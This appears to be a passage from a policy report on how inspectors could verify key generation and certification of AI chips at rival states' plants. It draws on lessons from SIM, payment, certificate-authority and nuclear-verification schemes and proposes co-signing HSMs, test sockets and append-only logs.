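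A standard visit lasts four days, or five if the plant also generates the keys for eSIMs. The auditors interview staff, examine how the plant has configured its HSMs, sample its records and review camera footage. They may ask for a demonstration key ceremony, in which staff create or load dummy keys. They can also send the plant a test order in advance and inspect how it processed the data. A first certificate normally lasts one year and later ones two years. A new plant can get a nine-month provisional certificate before it has any customers, but needs at least six weeks of live production before the follow-up audit.

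GSMA's *Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023) sets out the detailed rules. It requires staff to handle keys under dual control, which means a sensitive step needs two people, and split knowledge, which means nobody knows a whole key. A key may appear in readable form only inside an HSM. Anywhere else, staff must encrypt it or divide it into at least two components, each with its own custodian. The plant must log who did what, when and why, and the people who process the data must not be able to change the log.

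GSMA calls preventing duplicates a fundamental principle of the scheme, but it allows a duplicate when the operator buying the SIMs asks for one and it doesn't break technical standards or undermine the wider system. An agreement on AI chips shouldn't have this exception, because in a rival state the customer asking for the duplicate may be the government.

The counting rules are strict for finished cards. Two people count the cards that go into personalisation, cameras cover the final count and packing, and two employees from different departments watch the destruction of rejects. For the bare chip modules that go into the cards, GSMA accepts that quantities are "difficult to control" and lets a plant start from the number of good modules that the manufacturer reports for each reel. With AI chips, the manufacturer's count of good dies is one of the numbers an inspector most needs to check.

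GSMA also tracks where signing keys are. A plant must report any transfer of its eSIM signing key to a new location or HSM, and each eSIM's certificate must be traceable to the site that generated its data. GSMA prefers a separate signing certificate for each site. Tracking keys this way would help detect a plant lending its HSM to an undeclared site, although GSMA relies on the plant to report the move.

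### Test houses that handle other companies' keys

Siliconware, one of AMD's packaging and test partners, holds a GSMA certificate for its Taichung plant that is valid until October 2026 (GSMA, 2024). The plant writes hardware credentials into chips for a single customer. Qualcomm generates the credentials in San Diego and keeps them encrypted until they reach the chip. Siliconware runs the customer's test program on its testers but can't decrypt the data, and treats the key handling as a black box. The auditors excluded key handling from their audit of this site. GSMA (2024) also lists Qualcomm as the source of hardware credentials for ASE's plant in Kaohsiung.

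This arrangement protects Qualcomm from a dishonest test house, and Qualcomm's own site has a separate certificate. But an inspector who visited only the test house would learn almost nothing about whether two chips received the same key. If Huawei supplied an encrypted black box to a packager in Jiangyin, the inspector would have to audit Huawei as well.

Chip plants can also get a site certificate under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The certificate covers a factory's physical security, handling of materials, control of design data and deliveries, so that chip designers using the factory don't each need to commission a new audit. BSI (2025), Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, certified Amkor's wafer-test centre in Taiwan from March 2025 to May 2027. Amkor's certificate covers testing, storage, dispatch and, where a customer needs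 it, "pre-personalisation", which means loading some data into the chip before its final personalisation. A private laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, evaluated the site. BSI (2026) has also certified GlobalFoundries' wafer fab in Dresden until June 2028.

These certificates can be expensive to earn. According to Evertiq, GlobalFoundries spent several million euros over two years on security and IT upgrades in Dresden before an earlier certification, and its customer NXP pushed for the work. Plants recover some of the money by reusing the results. *Site certification*, from the certification body TrustCB, describes audit reports that both public and private schemes can reuse. But if a plant deceives one audit team, the mistake carries over to every scheme that reuses the report.

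### Payment terminals, root keys and Apple's servers

Payment terminals need secret keys to encrypt customers' PINs. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements Summary of Changes from v3.0 to v3.1* (2021) explains that companies that load these keys must follow a special annex of the card industry's rules. Under the split-knowledge rules in Securitm's copy of the *PIN Security Requirements*, two components of a key must travel by different channels, such as two courier companies. Sending them on different days with the same courier isn't enough.

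How staff divide the key also matters. The card industry's data-security standard, reproduced in Securitm's *Requirement 3.7.6*, doesn't count cutting a key into two parts as split knowledge. If staff cut a 128-bit key in half, each custodian has only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try instead of 2¹²⁸. The better method is to generate a random component as long as the key, then combine it with the key by exclusive-or to get the second component. For a four-bit key 1011 and a random component 0110, the second component is 1101. Either component alone is consistent with all 16 possible keys, and combining the two gives back 1011.

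The card industry also has rules for HSMs kept in another company's building, as an inspectorate's HSM would be if it were placed in a host's plant. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Technical FAQs* (2021) allow an HSM provider to use another company's data centre if the data centre's staff have no logical access to the HSMs. The provider's cameras must send their images to a server that the provider controls at another site, so the data centre can't quietly delete them.

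Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites, take the most care over their root keys, because browsers trust any certificate that traces back to one. The Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's rule-making group, require an authority to follow a written script when it creates a root key. Either a qualified auditor witnesses the whole process or the authority records it on video, and the auditor then reports whether the authority followed the script.

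ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain-name system, holds a more open ceremony for that system's root key. The ceremony has normally taken place four times a year since 2010, alternating between sites in Virginia and California, and is streamed online. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must bring the physical keys to the boxes that hold the HSM's smart cards. The volunteers come from different countries and employers, so no single organisation can order three of them to cooperate. Participants also compare a digest of the signing request with the one its sender calculated, so they know what the HSM is about to sign.

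Apple has an outside observer monitor some of its checks on the servers for Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for Apple's AI models on a phone. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, the company takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and activating a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data centre, several Apple teams check them again using data from independent sources, while the observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's own chip only after these checks, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one. Inspecting the hardware before certifying it is the right order for AI chips too. But Apple designs the chip, builds the server and issues the certificate, so the observer has to rely on Apple for much of the evidence.

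| Scheme | How often | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA, SIM plants | After one year, then every two years | GSMA | The plant, through GSMA |
| Common Criteria, chip plants | About every two years | The plant, from laboratories the agency has approved | The plant |
| PCI, key-injection facilities | Every two years under Visa's programme | The facility, from assessors the PCI council has qualified | The facility |
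| Certificate authorities | Every year, and when they create a root key | The authority, from qualified auditors | The authority |
| Apple's servers | Before servers enter service | Presumably Apple | Presumably Apple |

### Keys that leaked, matched or could be guessed

GSMA's scheme was already running when British and American intelligence agencies tried to obtain SIM keys in 2010. The Intercept reported in February 2015, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that GCHQ and the NSA had broken into the networks of Gemalto, then the largest SIM maker, and looked for files of keys being sent to operators. One document recorded about 300,000 keys for a Somali operator. Gemalto replied that the agencies had probably attacked it but had reached only its office networks, and that the attack couldn't have caused a massive theft of keys. It also said it had never supplied the Somali operator,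 so those keys may have come from another company.

The weakness was the transfer of keys to the operator, which needs a copy of the secret key in each SIM. Auditors could have found it by following a batch of keys to the operator and checking whether anyone sent them by ordinary email or file transfer. An AI chip that generates its own key pair avoids this problem because the registry needs only the public key.

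Making keys inside the device has its own risks. *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) reports a scan of the public internet that collected millions of keys from web servers, routers, firewalls and other equipment. About 5.6% of the hosts using TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, shared keys with other hosts in a way that appeared unsafe. Some used a default key from the manufacturer. Others had generated their keys at first startup, before gathering enough randomness, and so produced the same keys as other devices of the same model.

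The researchers could calculate the private keys of another 0.5% of TLS hosts because their RSA keys shared a prime with other keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. If one device's product is 143 and another's is 187, their greatest common divisor is 11, which gives 143 = 11 × 13 and 187 = 11 × 17. Real products have hundreds of digits, but finding a common divisor is still quick. A search for exact duplicates would miss these keys because their products are different.

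AI chips on a test floor are in much the same position as those routers because they generate their keys within seconds of first receiving power. The certificate authority should compare each new public key with every earlier one before signing, and run the common-divisor test if the keys are RSA. Caliptra's keys aren't RSA, so the inspector needs to check them for exact duplicates and examine the random number generator.

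Phone makers created another set of shared keys on purpose, because Android's compatibility rules told them to share each attestation key among at least 100,000 devices so that apps couldn't use it to track one phone. Some of these keys leaked, and people used them to make modified phones pass as genuine. If Google revokes such a key, it can affect every unmodified phone that shares it. Google has since developed Remote Key Provisioning, in which the factory registers a public key for each device and Google's servers later issue short-lived certificates. A check for one certified key per device would have flagged the old design from the start, although the designers had accepted the duplication for privacy reasons. There is no similar reason to hide which AI chip produced an attestation.

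The Infineon case is the most worrying for self-generation, because the keys would have been weak even if the factory had followed every rule. In October 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues and better known as ROCA, showed that Infineon's security chips had been making weak RSA keys since at least 2012. The chips made the keys internally, and some of the products were certified under Common Criteria and the American standard FIPS 140-2. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 affected identity cards.

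To save time, Infineon's software built every prime in the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is a product of many small primes and only *k* and *a* vary. This leaves far fewer possible primes. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years of work for one processor core, which an attacker could divide among thousands of rented ones.

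The formula also leaves a visible pattern in the public key. *M* is divisible by 11, and powers of 65537 leave a remainder of only 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so the public number does too. An ordinary RSA number can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. When divided by 37, the public number leaves a remainder of only 1, 10 or 26, while an ordinary one can leave any of 36. An ordinary number would match both patterns about once in 60 times, and checking more small primes makes a false alarm extremely unlikely.

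A check that takes a fraction of a second per public key would have revealed the fault in Infineon's software. GSMA's rule on randomness wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it lets plants either test their source of random numbers or show a certificate for it, and the fault was in how the software turned random numbers into primes. A careful designer could also evade a test for patterns in public keys by making the chip compute its private key from its identifier and a secret that the designer knows, using a strong one-way function. The public keys would look random to everyone else.

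PKfail, which the security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024, was a simpler mistake. American Megatrends supplies firmware to PC makers and included a test key at the root of Secure Boot, the feature that stops a computer from starting unapproved software. The test certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and PC makers were supposed to replace it. Many didn't, and Binarly found affected firmware dating back to 2012 on hundreds of models from Acer, Dell, Intel, Supermicro and others. The private key for one of the test certificates had also turned up in a public code repository. Comparing the root key in a finished PC with the supplier's known test keys would have caught the mistake. GSMA forbids test and live keys on the same operational system. An inspector at an AI chip plant should also read the root key out of sampled chips after final test and check it against known test keys.

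The closest parallel to certificates issued without a chip is the case of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that was used to intercept traffic in Iran. The signatures were valid because DigiNotar's own HSMs had made them. DigiNotar had passed its audits, and investigators found that the intruder had tampered with logs. Matching every HSM signature to an approved request, using records stored elsewhere, would have exposed the false certificates. Browser makers later pushed certificate authorities to publish certificates in public logs so that outsiders can look for ones that shouldn't exist.

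A 2025 case shows the limits of factory audits. That July, the Polish research company Security Explorations announced that it had extracted the private key from an eSIM chip made by Kigen. With the key and its matching certificate, the company could download operators' subscriber profiles in readable form. It also copied an Orange Poland subscription onto a second chip, which then received the subscriber's calls and messages.

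eSIM makers that want a GSMA signing certificate must have their sites certified, according to a reply from GSMA in Security Explorations' *GSMA eSA eUICC Inquiry*. But GSMA's guidelines state that the factory audit doesn't test the product. GSMA also told the researchers, in Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry*, that its requirement to notify outside parties of security incidents covers only those that affect the production site. The relevant check would have been to try to extract keys from sample chips.

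### Auditing a plant that intends to cheat

Most of these failures came from mistakes, outside thieves or design choices that seemed reasonable. The audits are designed for a site that wants to keep its keys safe and needs help finding its weak points. A plant under orders to hide AI chips would try to pass the audit while defeating its purpose.

Such a plant would find GSMA's visits easy to prepare for. It applies for an audit months in advance and agrees on a provisional agenda about a week before the auditors travel. It has to tell the auditors which rooms handle sensitive material, although they can ask for proof that other rooms don't. The key ceremony they watch may use dummy keys, and they can't take documents off the site. They normally spend four or five days there in the two years between renewals, which is less than 1% of the time. This is a sensible way to check whether an honest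 company has good habits, but it can't show what the plant does on the other days.

GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) UICC Production (UP)* (2025) certifies wafer personalisation at Tongxin Microelectronics' plant in Tangshan, in northern China. GSMA awarded the certificate because the site had met the standard during the audit and shown an "ability and intent" to keep meeting it. The certificate ran until October 2025 and made the plant responsible for continued compliance. It is encouraging that a Chinese chip plant let in auditors chosen by a foreign trade association, but under an agreement between rivals, the plant's intent to comply would be in doubt.

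Dual control is also much weaker against a state than against thieves. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal a key if given the chance. If a plant picks two employees at random and their decisions are independent, both would be willing about once in 10,000 times. But if a ministry orders both of them to copy the key, the second person adds no protection. Neither does GSMA's rule that the two people who destroy rejects should come from different departments. For dual control to work against a state, one of the two people has to answer to someone other than that state, as ICANN's volunteers do.

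In 2016, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an old signature method and had concealed its purchase of another authority, StartCom. Mozilla announced that it would stop accepting audits from WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. Most of the evidence came from outsiders who compared the certificates and noticed suspicious dates and technical details. The inspector of a chip plant should likewise collect certificates, die counts and test logs as the plant produces them, and store them where the host can't edit them, because a false record is harder to keep consistent when someone else holds the earlier records.

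The commercial schemes also rely on a penalty that may not work on a state. Mozilla could stop trusting WoSign's new certificates, and GSMA can withhold certification from a SIM plant, which would then lose customers. A government making AI chips for its own data centres doesn't need foreign customers to trust those chips. It would have to want something else from the agreement enough to let inspectors do much more than GSMA's auditors do.

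## Witnessing how keys are generated and signed

GSMA's auditors spend a few days at a plant every two years, but an inspectorate that doubts the plant's intentions would have to take part in issuing every certificate. In the procedure below, inspectors do this at final test, after recording and locking each die at wafer test. The procedure assumes that chips generate their own keys and, for simplicity, that the plant has one HSM.

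### The procedure, step by step

| Step | The inspector watches | The inspector holds | The inspector signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the software | Both sides compiling it and comparing hashes | A copy of every file | The list of approved hashes |
| 2. Install and seal the HSM | The wiring and the settings | One of two cabinet keys and one of two administrator cards | The record of the seals and settings |
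| 3. Create the signing key | The whole ceremony | A written copy of the public key's digest | The ceremony record |
| 4. Authorise the batch | The packages arriving at final test | The list of die identifiers from wafer test | The quota |
| 5. Sign the chips' requests | Traffic between the chip, the tester and the HSM | The recorder on the cable | Nothing by hand |
| 6. Export the log | Somebody reading out the HSM's counter | A full copy of the log | A receipt for the last entry |
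| 7. Close the batch | The count of packages without certificates | The list of cancelled identifiers | The closing statement |

Both sides compile the test program, the personalisation program and the firmware from the same source code, on their own computers, and compare the hashes. A match shows only that they have the same files, so the inspectorate's experts still have to read the code. In OpenTitan's *Signing Guide*, the build tools compute a digest of the software, which staff normally take to a secure facility and sign in a ceremony. An inspector could attend and check the digest against the agreed list. Because the designer could still sign a different program elsewhere, the inspector also has to hash each program on its way from the tester to the chip. Under the CHIPS Alliance guide, a tester can set up a Caliptra chip by sending commands through the debug port instead of loading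 a program, so the recorder has to cover that port too.

The chipmaker NXP offers a small HSM for factories that its customers don't trust. According to NXP's *OEM Trust Provisioning*, the customer loads the settings onto a smart card and seals it, after which the configuration tool no longer works. An HSM for AI chips should have a similar seal. One of the HSM's settings is how many people must approve an administrative action. OpenTitan leaves that setting to the HSM vendor's proprietary tools, so the inspectorate would have to vet those tools too.

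The sealed HSM then generates the plant's signing key, and each side writes down the digest of the public key. Nobody should back up the signing key, because someone could use the copy to sign certificates in another building. If the HSM breaks, the plant loses a day or two while both sides create a new key, but certificates already issued remain valid. The holder of the root key certifies the plant's key for a short period, such as three months. Who should hold the root key is a political question. Caliptra reserves 16 bytes of fuses for the manufacturing HSM's identifier, so each chip can hold a record of which HSM certified it.

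NXP's smart card has a production quota, the maximum number of devices it will provision. STMicroelectronics' STM32HSM-V2, which contract manufacturers use to load encrypted firmware, permanently deactivates itself after a set number of operations. A limit on the number alone is not strict enough for an inspector. In the earlier example, 2,100 packages with 4,200 compute dies reach final test, and 1,995 packages with 3,990 dies pass. If the quota were 4,200, the plant could use the other 210 certificates for keys on a laptop, with made-up identifiers. The quota should instead be a list of the 4,200 identifiers from wafer test, with one key allowed for each. Every certificate then names a die that the inspector can ask to see. On NXP's card, the quota is one of the settings that the customer loads before sealing. An HSM for AI chips would need to accept a new list for each batch, if both sides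 had signed it.

During production, the HSM checks each request's tag, checks that the identifier is on the list and unused, and compares the public key with every earlier one. If the power fails halfway through, the HSM can send the same certificate again, but it should never certify a second key for the same identifier. A die that has lost its key therefore counts as a reject, even if it otherwise works.

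NXP's log has a record for each device. The checking software verifies the log's integrity and lets the customer compare the total with the quota, and another command confirms that the log belongs to a particular card. But the customer supplies the private log-signing key as an ordinary file, and anyone with that file could write a false log. In a supervised plant, the HSM should create this key internally, and each log entry should include a hash of the previous one so that deleting an entry would break the chain of hashes.

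To close the batch, the inspector compares the HSM's counter with the log. In the example, the HSM has signed certificates for 3,990 dies, and the two sides cancel the other 210 identifiers. The failed packages go into a sealed store until they can be physically counted. The registry activates the certificates only after both sides have signed the closing statement. Until then the chips are hard to use, which gives the plant a good reason to resolve any discrepancy quickly.

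### How a plant could certify a laptop

These steps still rely on the tag to tell a chip from a laptop. If one ministry directs both the foundry and the OSAT, the foundry can give the OSAT the secret behind the tag. OpenTitan assumes this won't happen, and says only that its designers considered some mitigations.

Suppose the plant wants to use ten good dies in secret. It sends the HSM ten public keys from a laptop, each with one die's identifier and a correct tag. The HSM finds that the tags are valid, the identifiers unused and the public keys new, so it signs the keys. The quota, the counter and the log all agree.

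Baker and colleagues note that when designers, manufacturers and users may all collude under one government, many of the usual ways of gaining assurance no longer work, because they depend on trusting at least one of these parties. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally consider.

The most direct way to check that a finished package holds its key is to give the inspector a test socket. The plant puts the package into the socket, and the inspector's own equipment sends it a fresh random number to sign and checks the signature. If the key exists only on a laptop, the package can't produce a valid signature. The test is quick enough to run on every chip. At ten seconds each, Huawei's 1.5 million packages for 2026 would take about 4,200 hours, or just under half a year with one socket running continuously.

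The plant could respond by generating a key on a laptop and writing it into the chip, so that both the laptop and the chip can answer. To prevent this, the chip should generate its key while in the inspector's socket, using a program that the inspector's equipment loads. The plant could then get a copy only if the chip leaked its key or generated a predictable one.

A plant might also build one package that holds ten keys and present it ten times. To prevent this, the inspector should keep each tested package in a sealed tray until the whole batch has been tested. A metal enclosure around the socket would stop a package from relaying the inspector's question to a laptop by radio. Even with both measures, the inspector learns only that the key is in the package, and must still check whether the rest of the package is a compliant AI chip.

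Another remedy is to split the secret between wafer test and final test, as in the two-stage patent application, with the inspectorate supplying one of the two keys. The inspectorate's appliance would encrypt its key to a temporary public key from the die. But if the plant owns the tester that delivers the temporary key, it can substitute one generated on a laptop and obtain the inspectorate's secret. Splitting therefore works only if the inspectorate also controls the last section of cable to the die, which amounts to having a socket at wafer test. The plant would then have to deceive inspectors at both tests, perhaps in different cities.

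In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose randomly assigning the chips from each production line to testing facilities. This protects well against a single corrupt facility, because a foundry couldn't be sure that its rigged chips would be sent there. At least one facility has to be abroad or under the inspectorate's control, because random assignment offers no protection if the same government controls them all.

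The draw should take place after the HSM has signed, because a plant that knows where a batch is going before it requests certificates can confine its cheating to batches that won't be sent to the other site. The chosen batches should then go to that site for a second check. To prevent either side from steering the draw, each picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. They reveal the numbers only after both hashes have arrived, and the sum determines which batches are chosen. A host may well refuse to send its best chips abroad, in which case all the checking has to be done in the inspector's socket.

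### Inspection equipment that both sides can trust

A socket or an HSM is useful to the inspector only if the plant hasn't tampered with it. The plant will suspect that the inspector's equipment is there to steal secrets. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. Arms controllers call the inspector's checks on the equipment "authentication" and the host's checks "certification" (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). Both words have different meanings in computing.

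Each of the two kinds of check makes the other harder. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly disassemble it, with the inspectors present. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a building that the host controlled. Vavrek and colleagues point out that certification gives the host an excellent opportunity to tamper with the equipment. New START's rules were tolerable because the equipment was simple. It counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and the inspectors tested it with a known radioactive source.

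Measuring an actual warhead would reveal much more, so researchers have proposed an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes this as an electronic or software layer that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. A chip plant could use the same idea. The inspector's socket needs to report whether the chip signed correctly, but it doesn't need access to the chip's speed, test results or customer name.

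An HSM can leak information through the signatures it produces. Many signature methods use a new random number for every signature, and a rigged HSM could choose those numbers to encode a hidden message. The host would worry that the inspectorate's HSM was leaking the host's yield figures this way, while the inspectorate would worry that an HSM from the host was leaking the signing key. A method that always gives the same signature for the same input is safer, because either side can send a request twice and compare the results.

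Neither side can settle the matter by looking inside the HSM. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can yet completely inspect digital hardware with features smaller than a micrometre, and proposes an analogue information barrier instead. A chip plant can't use one, because an analogue circuit can't sign certificates.

The two sides can take sample HSMs apart. The inspectorate could bring ten identical HSMs, let the host choose several to dismantle, and install one of the others. This is easier than with many kinds of inspection equipment because the HSM holds no secrets until the key ceremony. Baker and colleagues suggest similar measures for monitoring devices in data centres: a simple, open design that is the same for all parties, physical scans, tear-downs of a random sample, and strict limits on what the device can transmit.

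Vavrek and colleagues offer a way to detect tampering without opening the box. Before handing over the equipment, the inspector runs it with a secret sequence of random settings, some of them abnormal, and records the outputs. After the host has had it, the inspector runs the same sequence and compares. They tried this with a gamma-ray detector that sorts its readings into 1,024 channels. Radioactive decay is random, so the two runs never match exactly. They measured the difference with

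χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − *p*′ⱼ)² / (*p*ⱼ + *p*′ⱼ),

where *J* is the number of channels and *p*ⱼ and *p*′ⱼ are the counts in channel *j* before and after. A result near 1 is what chance alone would produce. Counts of 100 and 114 in a channel contribute about 0.9, while counts of 100 and 150 contribute 10.

In one of two simulated attacks, malicious code duplicated a tenth of the detected gamma rays, but only during the hours when the host expected an inspection. A host could use this to hold back a tenth of a warhead's material. The code altered a software library, so hashing the analysis program would not have detected it. The tests detected both attacks.

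An HSM should be easier to test than a radiation detector, because its answers should match bit for bit with a test key and a signature method that uses no random numbers. The formula is needed only for noisy measurements such as power use. The inspector should repeat the tests after the host's examination and before the key ceremony.

The tests have a serious gap. Somebody could rig an HSM to sign anything when a request contains a particular 128-bit value, and random testing would almost certainly never hit that value. The equipment's builder could also have added the trigger before the first test, in which case both runs would match. Vavrek and colleagues describe authentication as an open problem in arms control. It would be better if neither side had to rely on the other's HSM.

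### Sharing the power to sign

| Arrangement | What each side has to trust | What happens if one part refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|
| One HSM built jointly | The common design and the finished device | Nothing gets signed |
| Two HSMs and two signatures | Its own HSM | The chip has one signature, which verifiers reject |
| Two HSMs that each hold a share of one key | Its own HSM and a more complicated protocol | Nothing gets signed, unless a third party has a share |
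| One key spread over chips from several makers | At least one chip in each group | That group stops |

Aarne and Petrie describe how rivals could design security hardware together. Each side would have to justify every design choice, which would make it harder to slip in a weakness. They cite two American encryption standards that people have suspected the NSA of weakening on purpose. Engineers could start from existing open designs, but the work would still be slow. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers, and two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time needed to replace older ones. A joint HSM would be a much smaller project because a plant needs only a few of them, but both sides would still depend on a single device.

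With two HSMs, each side buys or builds its own. The host's HSM and the inspectorate's HSM both sign the same certificate data:

certificate = (data, *Sig*_H(data), *Sig*_I(data)).

Here *Sig*_H is the host's signature and *Sig*_I the inspectorate's. A verifier accepts the chip only if both are valid. A hidden trigger in the host's HSM doesn't help the host, because the inspectorate's HSM also has to sign. Likewise, the inspectorate can't certify nonexistent Chinese chips without the host's signature. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar scheme for security processors, in which the device locks unless two chips from rival blocs give the same output. Their scheme needs a mutually trusted enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, but co-signing doesn't need one because anyone can check the two signatures on their own computer.

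The drawback of co-signing is mostly inconvenience. Two post-quantum signatures of the type Caliptra uses take up about nine kilobytes. Ordinary certificates have only one signature, so in practice each chip might have two certificates for the same key. The software that checks them must require both, because if a cloud company's software accepted either one alone, a host could go back to certifying laptops by itself.

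Threshold signing produces a single ordinary signature from several shares of a private key. Nobody ever has the complete key. In a scheme based on Schnorr signatures, the private key *x* is the sum of the shares, *x*₁ + *x*₂. To sign, each HSM takes its own random number *r*ᵢ and a number *e* calculated from the message, and returns

*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ*e*.

The two results add up to a valid signature for the complete key. In a toy example that keeps only remainders after division by 101, suppose the shares are 37 and 88, the random numbers are 10 and 50, and *e* = 5. The HSMs return 27 and 14, which add up to 41. The complete key would be 24, and signing with it directly gives 60 − 24 × 5 = −60, which also leaves a remainder of 41.

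The public key is the sum of two public shares, one from each HSM. If one HSM received the other's share first, it could choose its own so that the sum was a public key whose private key it already held. To prevent this, each HSM sends a hash of its share before either reveals the share itself, as in the random draw.

A threshold scheme can also require any two of three shares, for example with a neutral state holding the third. But the finished signature doesn't reveal which two parties took part, so if a certificate turns out to be false, it is harder to work out who approved it than with two separate signatures.

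Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, used threshold signing to deal with untrustworthy chips inside an HSM. Their device, called Myst, has 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, and the chips in each group come from different manufacturers. The three chips create a key together, and each keeps only its own share. If at least one of them is honest, the other two can't recover the key or forge a signature, even if they collude. The researchers give the chance that a group is secure as

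1 − *p*^*k*,

where *p* is the chance that a single chip is compromised and *k* is the number of chips. If *p* is one in ten, a group of three is secure 99.9% of the time.

This formula holds only if the chips fail independently. If all three manufacturers answer to one government, adding chips hardly helps. A group for a supervised plant should therefore include at least one chip from each side.

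Myst is fast enough for the job. All 40 groups together make 77 signatures a second, and a single group of three smart cards takes about half a second per signature. At that rate, one group could sign for all 3 million of Huawei's compute dies in about 18 days. One bad card can stop its group, but Mavroudis and colleagues argue that a card that stops working is easier to find and replace than one that secretly leaks keys.

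Myst has two limitations that are more important here. First, it uses Schnorr signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so the software that checks Caliptra's certificates would need changes, and the signatures would not withstand a quantum computer. Second, it protects the key but doesn't check whether the statements it signs are true. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that a compromised computer with permission to use the device can have it sign false statements. At a chip plant, such a computer could have Myst certify a laptop as a chip even if all 120 of its smart cards were honest. The inspectorate's part of the signer therefore has to check the identifiers itself and receive its requests from the inspector's own socket.

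Using two HSMs with two signatures seems like the best starting point, because both sides could use existing equipment. A side that doubts its own suppliers could also build its HSM with a design like Myst's.

### A log that neither side can rewrite

OpenTitan's registry is an ordinary database of certificates and revocations. Whoever runs it could delete an entry or show different versions to different people. An append-only log, like the public logs of website certificates, would make either detectable.

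The log's operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. With four certificates, the calculation is

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. Anyone can combine them with the certificate's hash and check whether the result matches the root. For a log of 3 million certificates, the proof takes 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes, and a chip or server could present it with the certificate. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. The operator signs each new root. The host, the inspectorate and outside observers compare the roots they have received, because an operator who showed them different logs would have to sign different roots.

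If verifiers refuse any certificate without such a proof, a secret certificate is useless. The inspectorate would see every certificate that the plant's key had signed, including any from an HSM that somebody had moved or copied. It could search for repeated identifiers and public keys, and for certificates issued while the plant was supposed to be closed. The host would see that the inspectorate hadn't invented chips to make the host look guilty or secretly revoked the certificates of real chips.

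A public log would also reveal commercial information. The identifiers should include each die's coordinates, so a competitor could map where on the wafer the good dies come from and estimate the yield. The log could instead list hashes, each computed from an identifier and a random number that only the host and the inspectorate know. Outsiders could still count the entries. Adding them in monthly batches would hide the plant's daily output but not its total, and a host that considers its total secret might insist on a log that only the parties can read.

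Log entries for a chip's key and a laptop's key look the same, and the log has no record of a chip that never received a certificate. Its main value is that it commits both sides to one version of events, which provides a reliable record to compare with a later physical check.

### Residents, surprise visits and cameras

Aarne and Petrie have the most detailed published plan for supervising this kind of production. They wrote it for the guarantee processors that would sit beside AI chips. The overseers would do the following:

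- lock the fabrication equipment to the approved design, so that making anything else requires a representative's permission;
- have somebody other than the manufacturer test every processor, ideally the international body or several states;
- watch every site with cameras and resident staff, for example one person from each major bloc at all times;
- control access and check employees' backgrounds for links to intelligence agencies;
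- ship parts in tamper-evident packaging, and assign finished devices to customers at random;
- pay outside researchers to find flaws, and invite intelligence agencies to try to defeat the whole process.

They conclude that compromising even a few chips would be extremely difficult, because an attacker would have to corrupt the fabrication equipment, the random assignment and a test site undetected. That seems right for a factory that an international body supervises from the start, but less convincing for an existing plant in a rival state. The host's own government would run the background checks, and a foundry that makes phone chips on the same machines would not want to ask a foreigner's permission to change products. Independent testing, cameras, resident staff and invited attacks would all work well there too. The invited attacks may be the most valuable, because only they would also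 test the inspectors.

Resident inspectors are expensive but have a good precedent. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and monitored what left the plant until 2001. Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that uses many such precedents, warns that they show a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective. The INF precedent is limited in this way because missiles, unlike chips or copied keys, are too big to carry out in a pocket.

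Unannounced visits need fewer people. Ansari rates inspections of fabrication plants as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A team that made 12 two-day visits a year would be present less than 7% of the time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that short notice makes it harder to clear away evidence, but a technician can remove a tray of chips in a minute. Visits are more useful for finding things that are hard to move, such as an undeclared tester or a second probe line.

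Cameras and sensors can run continuously at low cost. Nuclear inspectors protect them with tamper-indicating devices, authenticate the data and test the equipment. At a chip plant, each camera could sign its footage together with a fresh random number from the inspectorate, so that the host couldn't pass off an old recording as live. Signed footage could still show a staged scene, or the same package placed in the socket repeatedly. Hosts will object to cameras that can record their processes, so the cameras should point at the HSM cabinets, the inspector's socket and the sealed stores.

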